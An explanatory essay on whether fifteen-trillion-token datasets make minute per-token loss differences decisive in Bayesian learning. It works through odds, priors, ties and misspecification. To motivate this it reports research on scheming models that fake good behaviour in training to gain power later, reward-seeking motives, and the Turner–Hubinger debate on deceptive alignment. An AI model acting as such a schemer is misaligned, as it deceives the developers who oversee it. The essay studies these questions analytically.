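# Whether trillion-token datasets make tiny loss differences decisive in Bayesian learning

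## Loss, likelihood and why dataset size matters

Bayesian learning assigns probabilities to competing hypotheses and revises them as observations come in. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn by a different procedure. Their developers adjust billions of numbers inside a neural network until it predicts text well. The two procedures are connected because the loss, the score that developers try to lower in training, is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, which Bayes' rule uses to compare hypotheses. Training text now runs to more than ten trillion word fragments, and with that much data Bayes' rule turns even a minute difference in average loss into enormous odds in favor of the hypothesis with the lower loss. Whether real training is anywhere near that sensitive matters to researchers who try to predict what sort of model it will produce, and with what motives.

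### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of openly documented Swiss models with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and outputs each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. The loss on the token that actually comes next is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

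These figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. It equals about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms.

Logarithms come in because the probability of a whole text is a product. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, each in light of the tokens before it. The text as a whole then has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04. The three losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22 nats, which add up to 3.22, and 3.22 is minus the logarithm of 0.04. This works for a text of any length, and it does not require the tokens to be independent of one another (they plainly aren't), since each factor already takes the earlier tokens into account. For a hypothesis h and a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the average loss is

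L(h) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁ | h) + log p(x₂ | x₁, h) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, h)]

and multiplying by n gives

n × L(h) = −log p(data | h), or equivalently p(data | h) = exp(−n × L(h)).

So total loss is the negative log-probability of the data, and the data are more probable under a model with lower average loss.

Real training objectives depart from the formula in small ways. The Apertus models were pretrained on windows of 4,096 tokens and predicted each token without using text from other documents in the same window, so "the tokens before it" means the tokens before it in that document and window. Hernández-Cano and colleagues left about 2% of tokens out of the loss to discourage the models from memorizing passages word for word. The identity still holds for the tokens included in the loss, given the context the model had for each.

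A model that spread its probability evenly over the 131,072 tokens would have a loss of 11.8 nats per token. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested their design on a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and reached a training loss of 1.843 after 100 billion tokens, compared with 1.906 for a conventional baseline. A loss of 1.843 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 16% on the correct token. Although the difference between the two losses was only 0.063 nats, the new design matched the baseline's final loss with 30 to 40% fewer tokens.

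Comparisons of loss per token need a common vocabulary, because a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, less predictable tokens, which raises the average loss per token without making the model any worse. A loss gap, ΔL, is therefore the difference in average loss per token between two hypotheses about the same sequence of tokens.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A hypothesis here is anything that assigns probabilities to the data. For a coin, one example is "heads comes up 60% of the time". For a neural network, a hypothesis is one complete setting of the weights (parameters), or a region of settings that behave alike. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, written exp(−n × L(h)) in the formula above. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

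Bayes' rule connects the three, and for two rivals A and B it takes a convenient form:

posterior odds of A against B = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is p(data | A) divided by p(data | B). The absolute likelihoods never matter by themselves. This is just as well, because for long texts they are absurdly small: at 1.843 nats per token, fifteen trillion tokens have a likelihood of about exp(−28 trillion). What counts is how much worse the competitor does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes this central to its account of Bayesian reasoning: evidence comes to support a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

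In a drawer of coins, nine out of ten are fair and the rest are biased, landing heads 60% of the time. Somebody draws a coin and tosses it 100 times. The prior odds that it is biased are 1 to 9. Every head multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and every tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. With 60 heads and 40 tails, the likelihood ratio is 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5, so the posterior odds are 7.5 to 9. The coin is still slightly more likely to be fair, because only one coin in ten is biased.

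The same calculation works with losses. On those 100 tosses the fair hypothesis has an average loss of 0.693 nats per toss and the biased hypothesis 0.673. The gap of 0.020 nats, over 100 tosses, adds up to 2.01 nats, and exp(2.01) is 7.5 again. Other outcomes give other answers:

| Heads in 100 tosses | Average loss, fair | Average loss, biased | Likelihood ratio, biased to fair | Posterior odds, biased to fair |
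|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.693 | 0.714 | 0.13 | 1 to 69 |
| 55 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.99 | 1 to 9 |
| 60 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 7.5 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 65 | 0.693 | 0.653 | 57 | 6.3 to 1 |

A hundred tosses is too few to decide between hypotheses this close. With 1,000 tosses and the same 60% of heads, the gap per toss is still 0.020 nats, but the total is 20.1 nats and the likelihood ratio is about 560 million, so a prior of 1 to 9 has little effect on the result. The total gap grows in proportion to the number of data points, and the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with that total.

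The row for 55 heads shows how the empirical loss, which is the loss on the observed data, can differ from the population loss, which is the expected loss on the source of the data (here, the coin). If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the biased hypothesis beats the fair one by 0.020 nats per toss in the long run. But 55 heads in 100 tosses is an unremarkable result for such a coin, and on those tosses the two hypotheses do equally well. Bayes' rule is applied to the observed data, so it uses the empirical loss. The population loss measures how well a model will do on new text. Nobody can compute it for human writing, so developers estimate it by testing the model on text it has not trained on.

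The same rule applies to neural networks, though the calculation is more involved. In *You Are What You Eat*, a paper on how training data shapes what models learn, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) weight each setting of the parameters by its prior times exp(−n × empirical loss). They then integrate these weights over a region to get its share of the posterior. The posterior odds between two kinds of solution are the ratio of two such integrals, so they depend on how many settings implement each solution as well as on the loss.

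### How training finds a solution

Developers train large models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which here includes variants such as Adam) rather than by computing a posterior. Training starts from random weights. At each step the software draws a batch, a small sample of the text, and measures the model's average loss on it. It then calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Each step is noisy because a different batch would have given a slightly different direction. The size of the step depends on a setting called the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end so that the weights settle. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training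 of a model with 375 billion parameters over 450,000 steps, each on a batch of about 33.6 million tokens. The team kept the learning rate high throughout pretraining and then averaged four late snapshots of the weights, which has a similar settling effect. Either way the outcome is one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian learner would end with a probability for every possible set. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that the weights SGD finds need not be the most probable ones under the posterior. Much of the argument about tiny loss gaps depends on how closely the two procedures agree.

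The batches of *K2-Horizon* total 15.1 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained both Apertus models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at the rate they give for their own text (about 3,000 words per 4,096 tokens). The Kimi Team reports 15.5 trillion tokens in *Kimi K2* (2025). All later worked examples therefore use n = 1.5×10^13, a round figure that describes several well-documented models.

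Some models train on more tokens than this. Four of the smaller models in the K2-Horizon family saw about 22 trillion tokens each, and DeepSeek-AI used 32 and 33 trillion for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The likelihood ratio depends on n only through the product of n and the loss gap, so doubling the data has the same effect as doubling the gap. With n = 3×10^13, every threshold that follows would be half as large.

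Treating each token as a data point is common practice. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which draws on figures from the research group Epoch AI, counts individual tokens for models that predict the next word. It also counts only unique data points, which is right for a Bayesian analysis because a second pass over the same text gives SGD more steps but adds no new evidence. The number of tokens processed therefore overstates n for a run that repeats much of its data.

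### Slack

Interest in very small loss gaps comes largely from attempts to predict the motives of AI systems. A model might be helpful in training because it has the goals its developers intended, because it wants high scores, or because it wants something else and sees good behavior as the way to get it. These possibilities can look nearly the same from outside. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that similar or even identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes after deployment. To work out which motive training favors, researchers therefore look for subtler advantages. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and involves no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends.

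Advantages of this sort may be tiny. The philosopher Carlsmith roughly estimates two of them in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behavior in training to gain power later. Such a "schemer" is at a disadvantage because it has to work out that doing well in training serves its real goal. Ten steps of this reasoning would use about 0.1% of the computation in a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence. Its goal might be simpler to represent than a concept like honesty, which would be an advantage, but he estimates that this would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He thinks the first effect outweighs the second, but he doubts that training is sensitive to either and suggests that both could be lost in the noise from choices such as when to stop training. To use these percentages in Bayes' rule, one would first have to convert them into loss gaps in nats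 per token. Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and invites readers to attempt a more rigorous one.

How strong these arguments are depends on what Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, calls slack, the room that training leaves for models that score below the best they could. In a low-slack regime, if a certain kind of model would earn less reward than it could, that is a strong reason to think training won't produce it. In a high-slack regime it is a weak reason, and one should be less certain about what training will produce. Carlsmith compares the low-slack regime to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and the high-slack regime to a firm where people drink martinis at lunch and only need to make some money some of the time. He concedes that he has no good way to make the distinction much more precise, and that thinking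 in these terms may turn out to be misleading.

Slack concerns only solutions that score worse. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in settings where coins are the only gold objects. A model whose goal is to get gold things in general does exactly as well there as one whose goal is to get gold coins, so even the strictest training could produce either. The two models have the same loss, so no amount of such data will change the odds between them.

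Where a gap exists, Carlsmith guesses that pretraining leaves less slack than the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for particular outputs. He also thinks developers may be able to reduce slack by training longer and on more data. He doesn't estimate how much a given amount of extra data would reduce it, but Bayes' rule, applied to trillions of tokens, appears to give an estimate.

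## The argument that tiny gaps become decisive

Bayes' rule gives its estimate most simply for two fixed hypotheses, such as two complete settings of a network's weights that stay the same while the data come in. Let A be the one with the higher average loss and B the one with the lower, so that the loss gap is ΔL = L(A) − L(B). The likelihood of each is exp(−n × L), and dividing one by the other gives

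p(data | A) / p(data | B) = exp(−n × L(A)) / exp(−n × L(B)) = exp(−n × ΔL)

With this ratio, the odds form of Bayes' rule becomes

posterior odds of A against B = prior odds × exp(−n × ΔL)

The odds in favor of B grow by the inverse factor, exp(n × ΔL). The losses affect this factor only through their difference, so a gap of a billionth of a nat changes the odds by the same factor whether both models are excellent or both are terrible.

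The three-token text from the first section provides a check. Suppose a rival model gives the second token a probability of 0.12 instead of 0.1 and agrees on the other two. The text is then 1.2 times as probable under the rival (0.048 against 0.04). The rival's average loss is 1.012 nats instead of 1.073, a gap of 0.061, and exp(3 × 0.061) gives the same ratio of 1.2.

### Why the tokens need not be independent

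Mathematical treatments of Bayesian learning often assume independent data points. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) makes this assumption for a model of single bits and writes the combined likelihood of n draws as exp(−n × average loss). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey of open problems for mathematicians, also works with independent samples. Theorems about how the posterior behaves as n grows use this assumption, but the formula for the odds doesn't need it, because each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account.

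Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, treat language models as file compressors. They start by requiring that the probability of a string equal the sum of the probabilities of all its one-symbol extensions, which is a much weaker condition than independence. This condition assumes nothing about the source of the text, so it holds for a sonnet, a log file or a list of random digits.

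The calculation also works one token at a time. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* (2016), a study of the digits of irrational numbers, describes two equivalent ways to update on new data. One is to recompute the likelihood ratio from all the data. The other is to compute a ratio for the new data given the old and multiply it by the earlier ratio. For a language model, this means conditioning each token's probability on its context. Suppose a document quotes the same sentence twice. At the second occurrence, two competent models will both give nearly all their probability to the right words, so the ratio between them will be close to 1 and the odds will barely change. The formula therefore accounts for dependence between tokens, because tokens that both hypotheses already predict from the context add almost no evidence.

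A limited context window weakens this protection. If the sentence reappears in another document, the model has no access to the earlier copy, and any gap between A and B on that sentence counts a second time. Delétang and colleagues cut their test files into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each without any history, because sliding the window along byte by byte would have taken far too long. The arithmetic stays exact for such a model, because a predictor with no memory of other windows is a hypothesis that the windows are independent. But that hypothesis is false of the web, where people often copy text, and treating copies as fresh evidence can make the odds look stronger than they should.

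The identity is exact only for the empirical loss, and a small empirical gap may be sampling noise.

### The numbers at fifteen trillion tokens

The table shows n × ΔL for n = 1.5×10^13 tokens. Its last column shows the product for the same gaps with a dataset of only a billion tokens.

| Loss gap (nats per token) | Total evidence at 1.5×10^13 tokens (nats) | Likelihood ratio, B to A | Likelihood ratio with 10^9 tokens |
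|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 15,000,000 | about 10^6,500,000 | about 10^434 |
| 10^-9 | 15,000 | about 10^6,514 | 2.7 |
| 10^-10 | 1,500 | about 10^651 | 1.1 |
| 10^-11 | 150 | about 10^65 | 1.01 |
| 10^-12 | 15 | 3.3 million | 1.001 |
| 10^-13 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.0001 |
| 10^-14 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.00001 |

A gap of 10^-9 nats means that the two models' typical probabilities for the correct token differ by one part in a billion. No one would notice the difference in a sample of their writing. The gap is 63 million times smaller than the 0.063 nats between the two designs that the Apertus developers compared. After a billion tokens, it gives odds of 2.7 to 1, which is weak evidence, but after fifteen trillion the odds take more than six thousand digits to write out.

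The change from negligible to decisive is also abrupt. At a gap of 10^-13 nats the odds are 4.5 to 1, about what a suggestive but inconclusive experiment might give. At ten times that gap they are about 3 million to 1. The gap that shifts the odds by a factor of e is 1/n, here about 6.7×10^-14 nats. Gaps well below 1/n barely change the posterior, and a gap a few dozen times 1/n is enough to decide most comparisons between two fixed hypotheses with roughly equal prior probabilities.

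The digits of irrational numbers provide a real example of evidence accumulating this way. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* compares the hypothesis that all ten digits are equally frequent with a rival that leaves their frequencies open. After 100 million digits, the evidence favored equal frequencies by 69.7 nats, a factor of 1.86×10^30, or an average of 7×10^-7 nats per digit. The example is an imperfect match because the rival was a family of hypotheses averaged under a prior, and the average gap per digit for such a family shrinks as more digits come in. When two fixed hypotheses differ in population loss, the average gap per observation settles at a constant value and the total grows in proportion to n.

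### A behavior that matters on one token in a billion

An average gap of 10^-10 nats per token could come from an imperceptible difference spread evenly across the whole dataset, but it could equally come from a clear difference on a handful of tokens and none on the rest.

Suppose a model has a quirk that affects only one token in a billion. On those tokens its loss is 0.1 nats higher, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about a tenth, say from 50% to 45%. Fifteen trillion tokens contain 15,000 such cases, so the total extra loss is 15,000 × 0.1 = 1,500 nats. The odds against this model, relative to an otherwise identical one, are about 10^651 to 1. At the Apertus developers' ratio of words to tokens, those 15,000 tokens amount to about 11,000 words, roughly the length of a long magazine article, scattered through 11 trillion words.

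The data provide little evidence against a quirk that is rare enough. If the quirk appears on one token in a trillion, the data contain fifteen cases and 1.5 nats of evidence, or odds of 4.5 to 1 against it. If it appears once in the dataset, the odds shift by a factor of 1.1. A quirk that never comes up in training has no evidence against it.

This result assumes that the two models are "the same in every other way", because the odds depend on the net gap over all tokens. If the circuitry behind the quirk also improves predictions on ordinary text by a billionth of a nat per token, the gain is 15,000 nats, ten times the loss, and the odds favor the quirky model just as heavily. Predicting which of two models the data favor therefore requires knowing the sign of a very small average gap per token, which can't be determined from a single disadvantage, however obvious.

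### What the prior can offset

The prior odds multiply the likelihood ratio, so a strong enough prior can cancel any finite amount of evidence. How strong it must be depends on how one assigns priors. A standard choice in the theory of prediction gives a program that is k bits long a prior weight of 2^−k, so each extra bit halves the weight. Delétang and colleagues describe the Solomonoff predictor, an idealized Bayesian learner that mixes all computable predictors with these weights. They point out that a predictor's length doesn't depend on the amount of data. The penalty for a longer program therefore stays fixed as the advantage from better prediction grows with every token.

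Suppose B is a million bits longer than A. Its prior odds relative to A are 2^−1,000,000, a penalty of a million × 0.693 = 693,000 nats. Spread over 1.5×10^13 tokens, this is about 4.6×10^-8 nats per token. B ends up more probable than A only if its average loss is lower by more than that. A gap of 10^-9 nats per token makes up for only about 21,600 extra bits, and a gap of 10^-12 for about 22.

A million bits is small for a neural network. Delétang and colleagues store each parameter in 16 bits, so a million bits holds 62,500 parameters, while a model may have hundreds of billions. When data are scarce, a model's own size can far outweigh the space it saves. In their tests, Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, whereas the ordinary compression program gzip compressed it to 32.3%. But once they added the model's size to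 the compressed file, the total was 14 times as large as the original. At the same rates of compression, Llama 2 would need about 60 gigabytes of text to make up for its size and match gzip. Fifteen trillion tokens, at around four bytes each, are a thousand times as much text.

This measure of complexity is description length, which is convenient for individual programs. For a region of a network's weights, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use a complexity penalty that grows with the logarithm of n, still far more slowly than n × ΔL.

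### Exact ties

A larger dataset makes tiny loss differences decisive, but it has no effect on the odds between two hypotheses with exactly the same total loss. In that case ΔL is 0, exp(−n × 0) is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Someone who starts out thinking A is three times as likely as B will still think so after fifteen trillion tokens or fifteen quadrillion.

Exact ties are easy to construct, because two models tie whenever they give the same probability to every training token, even if they differ on inputs that training never includes. Levine describes something close to this in small networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group. Several algorithms fit the training examples equally well, and the mathematical building blocks a network uses vary with its random starting point. Levine treats the selection among networks with equally low loss as a safety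 problem because they can behave differently on inputs unlike those they trained on. *Patterning* (2026) shows that the posterior favors the less complex of two regions of weights when their losses are equal.

A small amount of data can break a tie between two hypotheses. In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, developers need only include a situation where a gold cupcake is easier to get than a coin. The equivalent for next-token prediction would be a thousand new tokens on which one hypothesis does worse by 0.1 nats per token. Those tokens supply 100 nats of evidence, or odds of about 10^43 to 1, whether the rest of the dataset contains a million tied tokens or fifteen trillion. Developers need data on which the hypotheses' predictions differ to separate them, and a larger dataset helps only to the extent that it contains such data.

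### The premises

The argument so far is undisputed arithmetic, but arithmetic alone doesn't establish that training leaves almost no room for a slightly worse solution. Let A be the worse solution and B a better one that the same network could implement.

1. **The gap between A and B is nonzero.** This excludes exact ties. It also excludes cases where the network has no better alternative to offer, since the odds against A are always odds in favor of something else.
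2. **The gap on the training data reflects a real one.** This excludes gaps that come from chance in which tokens ended up in the dataset.
3. **Differences in prior probability and complexity are smaller than n × ΔL.** This excludes a B so much longer, or so much rarer among the possible settings of the weights, that its better predictions can't make up for it.
4. **Training selects as the posterior does.** This excludes a training process that stops before it reaches B, or that never gets near it, or that responds to differences in loss much less sharply than exp(−n × ΔL) implies.

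Computing the posterior doesn't require the premise about chance, because Bayes' rule uses the observed data whatever produced them. The premise does matter for prediction. A researcher who argues that a scheming model would do slightly worse, because it devotes effort to thinking about its goals, is reasoning about performance on typical text. That argument applies to a particular training run only if the gap on that run's data has the same sign and is large enough to matter.

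The premise about complexity is more demanding than the table suggests, because odds of 10^6,514 between two settings can be outweighed by a difference in how many settings behave each way. A network with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings, a number with more than 38 billion digits. If all settings have the same prior weight, and those that behave like A outnumber those that behave like B by more than 10^6,514 to 1, then A is the more probable kind of solution even though each A-setting is far less probable than each B-setting. Whether this happens in a real network depends on the geometry of the loss, which can't be determined by multiplying n by ΔL.

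If all four premises hold, the conclusion is very strong. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reach a version of it for the posterior, in which the more accurate solution dominates once n is large enough, even if it is more complex, and developers get what they asked for. They say explicitly that extending this to training depends on the hypothesis that SGD finds the solutions that the posterior weights most heavily. Levine calls it a central open question whether the Bayesian account predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. The premise about SGD seems the least secure of the four, since the other three concern the data and the network, and a Bayesian could in principle check them without running SGD.

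### Turner and Hubinger on how tightly loss constrains training

The AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger argued about this after Carlsmith published his report on scheming. Hubinger is a leading proponent of the worry about deceptive alignment, the term that *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses for roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming. He suggested that working out how to do well in training is hard, and that having some long-term goal might be the easiest way for a model to do it. Such a model could work out what to do in training from its goal and its knowledge of the world, whereas a model that aimed directly at pleasing its trainers would need to store a description of what pleases them.

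Turner objected to arguments in which people describe an algorithm in English, think of another that would get a slightly lower loss, and conclude that SGD will be pushed toward the second. He holds that loss does not constrain trained models that tightly. He pointed to early stopping, in which developers end training while the loss is still falling because they can use the computing power better elsewhere. He also cited distillation, in which a small network learns from the full set of probabilities that a larger network produces instead of from the raw data alone. The small network reaches a substantially lower loss than the same kind of network trained in the ordinary way from random weights, even if that training runs until it stops improving, so ordinary training must miss some settings with lower loss. He added that theory does not show that loss constrains models this tightly either.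 The best theoretical guarantee he knew of for a classifier of handwritten digits put its error at no more than 2.7%, when the real figure was 2%. That guarantee is a real achievement, but it is far too imprecise to support arguments from minute differences in loss.

Hubinger answered that of course there is strong pressure to do well in training, since that is the point of training. He denied claiming that a model must think about training to succeed at it, and said that an aligned model would do well without aiming to. He thinks SGD selects on some combination of loss and inductive biases, the tendencies of training to favor some solutions over others for reasons other than loss. Nobody knows how to weigh the two against each other, so he fixes one and studies the other. For example, he assumes the level of performance that powerful future models will have and asks which sort of model reaches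 it most easily.

Turner found this more reasonable but denied that anyone knows SGD selects on such a combination, at least in the sense Hubinger's conclusions require. He described each update as reducing the loss a little in the locally steepest direction, and said "training selects for low-loss algorithms" needs a more precise meaning before anyone can build on it. Hubinger said he was confused about what Turner believed, since he thought training obviously selects for algorithms that get low loss.

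Turner and Hubinger were partly talking about different things. Neither questioned whether real gaps exist or whether a finite dataset reveals them. Turner disputes the premise that training selects models the way the posterior does, and he rejects even the looser version in which SGD trades loss against simplicity in some unknown proportion. Hubinger accepts the looser version. He doesn't need the full argument from tiny gaps, and it would undermine his approach, because if a billionth of a nat outweighed every difference in complexity, asking which model is simplest at a given level of performance would have little point unless the losses tied exactly. Since he doesn't specify how much loss SGD trades for simplicity, he also leaves open the premise about prior and complexity differences.

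Turner's evidence counts against a literal reading of the Bayesian formula. If distillation reaches a loss even 0.01 nats per token lower with the same network, the gap adds up to 150 billion nats over fifteen trillion tokens, and only an enormous difference in complexity could explain why a posterior sampler would not land on the lower-loss solution. The evidence is weaker when both solutions are easy for SGD to reach. SGD might fail to find a much better setting in a remote part of weight space and still reliably settle on the slightly better of two nearby ones. A schemer and an honest model could both be easy to reach, or one could be remote.

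The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, argues in *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI* that anyone who expects a powerful model not to "play the training game", meaning do whatever earns the most reward, is claiming to understand a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. She would want researchers to predict such shortfalls in advance, and be right many times, before she relied on one. Distillation partly meets this demand because it shows that ordinary training falls short. But it doesn't show which behaviors the shortfall favors, and a developer who hopes the shortfall will produce an honest model would need to know that.

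## When large odds reflect chance

The argument from tiny gaps depends on a gap on the training data being real, meaning that it would reappear in new text from the same source. A gap of 10^-9 nats per token gives odds of 10^6,514 to 1, but chance can produce even odds this large. How easily it does so depends on how much the two hypotheses disagree from token to token, and the average gap is a poor guide to that disagreement.

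### A random walk with drift

For each token, let d be the log-probability that hypothesis B assigns it given the context, minus the log-probability that A assigns it, so d is positive when B predicts better. The sum of d over the dataset is the log-likelihood ratio, and its exponential multiplies the prior odds of B against A. Let ΔL be the mean of d over the distribution the text comes from, which equals A's population loss minus B's, and let σ be the standard deviation of d across tokens.

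If the values of d are independent, their sum after n tokens is a random walk with drift, with mean nΔL and standard deviation σ√n. The drift, nΔL, grows faster than the spread, σ√n, so the better hypothesis eventually takes a permanent lead. Drift and spread are equal when n = (σ/ΔL)². With much less data than that, the sum is almost as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one, even though its magnitude may already be very large.

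### When one of the hypotheses is true

Suppose the text really does come from B, and A is a close imitation. In that case σ can't be much larger than the gap suggests. The ratio of A's probability to B's on a token is exp(−d), and its average over tokens drawn from B is exactly 1, because A's probabilities add up to 1. For small d, exp(−d) is about 1 − d + d²/2. The average can equal 1 only if the average of d is about half the average of d², which gives

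σ² ≈ 2ΔL

The coins from the drawer fit this rule. The gap between the fair coin and the 60% coin was 0.020 nats per toss, so the rule gives a variance of 0.040, and direct calculation gives 0.039.

For a gap of 10^-9, σ is about 4.5×10^-5, and the spread over 1.5×10^13 tokens is about 170 nats. The drift is 15,000 nats, or 87 times the spread, so chance could not realistically reverse the result. For a gap of 10^-13, the drift is 1.5 nats and the spread is 1.7. The false hypothesis then wins about one time in five, but only by modest odds. In general, when the data come from B, the probability that they favor A by a factor of K or more is at most 1/K. Million-to-one odds for the false hypothesis therefore have at most a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Someone who knew that one of the two hypotheses was true could trust large odds.

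### When both are wrong

Nobody expects any setting of a network's weights to reproduce the probabilities of human writing exactly. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified if none of them is exactly true. In a misspecified set, a small ΔL no longer implies a small σ, because two wrong hypotheses can make different mistakes on millions of passages and still have almost the same average loss.

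If σ = 0.01, the two hypotheses' probabilities for the correct token typically differ by about 1%, say 0.500 against 0.505. Two networks trained from different random starting weights probably differ by more. With σ = 0.01, the spread over 1.5×10^13 tokens is about 39,000 nats, more than twice the drift of 15,000. The table gives the chance that the worse hypothesis comes out ahead when the true gap is 10^-9.

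| σ (nats per token) | Drift (nats) | Spread (nats) | Chance that the worse hypothesis comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000045 (better hypothesis true) | 15,000 | 170 | negligible |
| 0.001 | 15,000 | 3,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 39,000 | 35% |
| 0.1 | 15,000 | 390,000 | 48% |

At σ = 0.01, the posterior will almost certainly put practically all its weight on one hypothesis, but about a third of the time it will be the wrong one. The total has only about one chance in 5,000 of landing within 10 nats of zero, where the odds would be below 22,000 to 1. Reducing the risk of favoring the wrong hypothesis to 1% would require a dataset about 36 times as large.

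Whether large odds reflect chance therefore depends on σ, which depends on how far apart the two hypotheses are. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) worked out the variance of the log-likelihood ratio for pairs of linear regression models, with each model's likelihood averaged over its prior. They found that the variance rises with the distance between the two models' best approximations to the data. How wrong the models are affects the variance only indirectly, because very wrong models can be farther apart.

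The quirk that appears on one token in a billion produces hardly any noise, because only 15,000 tokens contribute to the total. Even if d has a standard deviation of a full nat on those tokens, the spread is about 120 nats, compared with a drift of 1,500 nats. An argument that compares one network with a slightly altered copy of itself can therefore survive the objection from chance. A claim about two networks whose solutions differ throughout is much harder to defend. Comparisons between a scheming model and an honest one could be of either kind.

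### Yang and Zhu on equally wrong models

Evolutionary biologists noticed this problem when using Bayesian methods to infer family trees from DNA. The first such calculation, for five species of apes, gave the most probable tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. Later studies found near-certainty so routinely that biologists began reporting a probability only when it was below 100%. Some of these results had to be spurious, because different assumptions about how DNA evolves produced conflicting trees from the same data, each with very high probability.

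Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, traced the pattern to misspecification. Their simplest case is a fair coin and two hypotheses, one that it lands heads 40% of the time and one that it lands heads 60% of the time. The hypotheses are equally wrong and start with equal probabilities. No number of tosses contains any real evidence for one over the other, so a probability of one half for each would seem the sensible answer. But each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction and each tail by 1.5 in the other. After n tosses the surplus of heads or tails is typically around √n, so the odds run to about 1.5 to the power √n. Yang and Zhu calculated how often the posterior stays between 1% and 99%:

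| Tosses | Share of datasets with a posterior between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

Their approximation gives a share of about two in a million for 1.5×10^13 tosses. The posterior puts nearly all its probability on a bias toward heads in half the datasets and on a bias toward tails in the other half.

Exact ties in loss between distinct hypotheses may be rare, so near-ties matter more. Yang and Zhu changed the 40% hypothesis to 42%, making it slightly less wrong than the 60% hypothesis. With 1,000 tosses, the 60% hypothesis still got a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The risk of such a result stayed above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. They concluded that, as data accumulate, the method becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable.

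The random walk explains these figures. The gap between the 42% and 60% hypotheses is 0.0074 nats per toss, and σ is 0.364, three times what the rule for a true hypothesis would give. After 1,000 tosses, the drift is 7.4 nats and the spread is 11.5. Yang and Zhu also compared 42% with 40%, which err in the same direction, and the less wrong hypothesis won easily. The gap is the same, because 40% and 60% are equally far from fair, but the spread after 1,000 tosses is only 1.3 nats.

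They found the same behavior in simulated DNA. They generated sequences for four species from a known tree with one very short branch, letting some positions evolve faster than others, and analyzed the data with a model that assumed a single rate. All the candidate trees were therefore wrong as statistical models, but the true tree was the least wrong, so with unlimited data the analysis would favor it. At 10,000 positions, however, the analysis gave the true tree a probability below 1% in a quarter of the datasets, and gave a wrong tree more than 99% in a sixth of them.

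Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved a general version for independent data. When drift and spread are of similar size and the dataset is large, the posterior probability of the better model is close to 1 or 0. It is close to 1 with probability Φ(drift/spread), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the models are equally good, drift is zero and each model has a one-half chance of a posterior probability close to 1. For a gap of 10^-9 with σ = 0.01, drift divided by spread is 0.39, so the better model's posterior probability is close to 1 in 65% of cases.

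A published case from economics suggests that such reversals also happen outside simulations. Oelrich and colleagues re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, in which one version had received a posterior probability of 0.99. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 artificial datasets made by resampling blocks of the original data. In about 35% of these datasets, one version again received a probability above 0.99, but five different versions did so across the datasets.

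### Where a misspecified posterior concentrates

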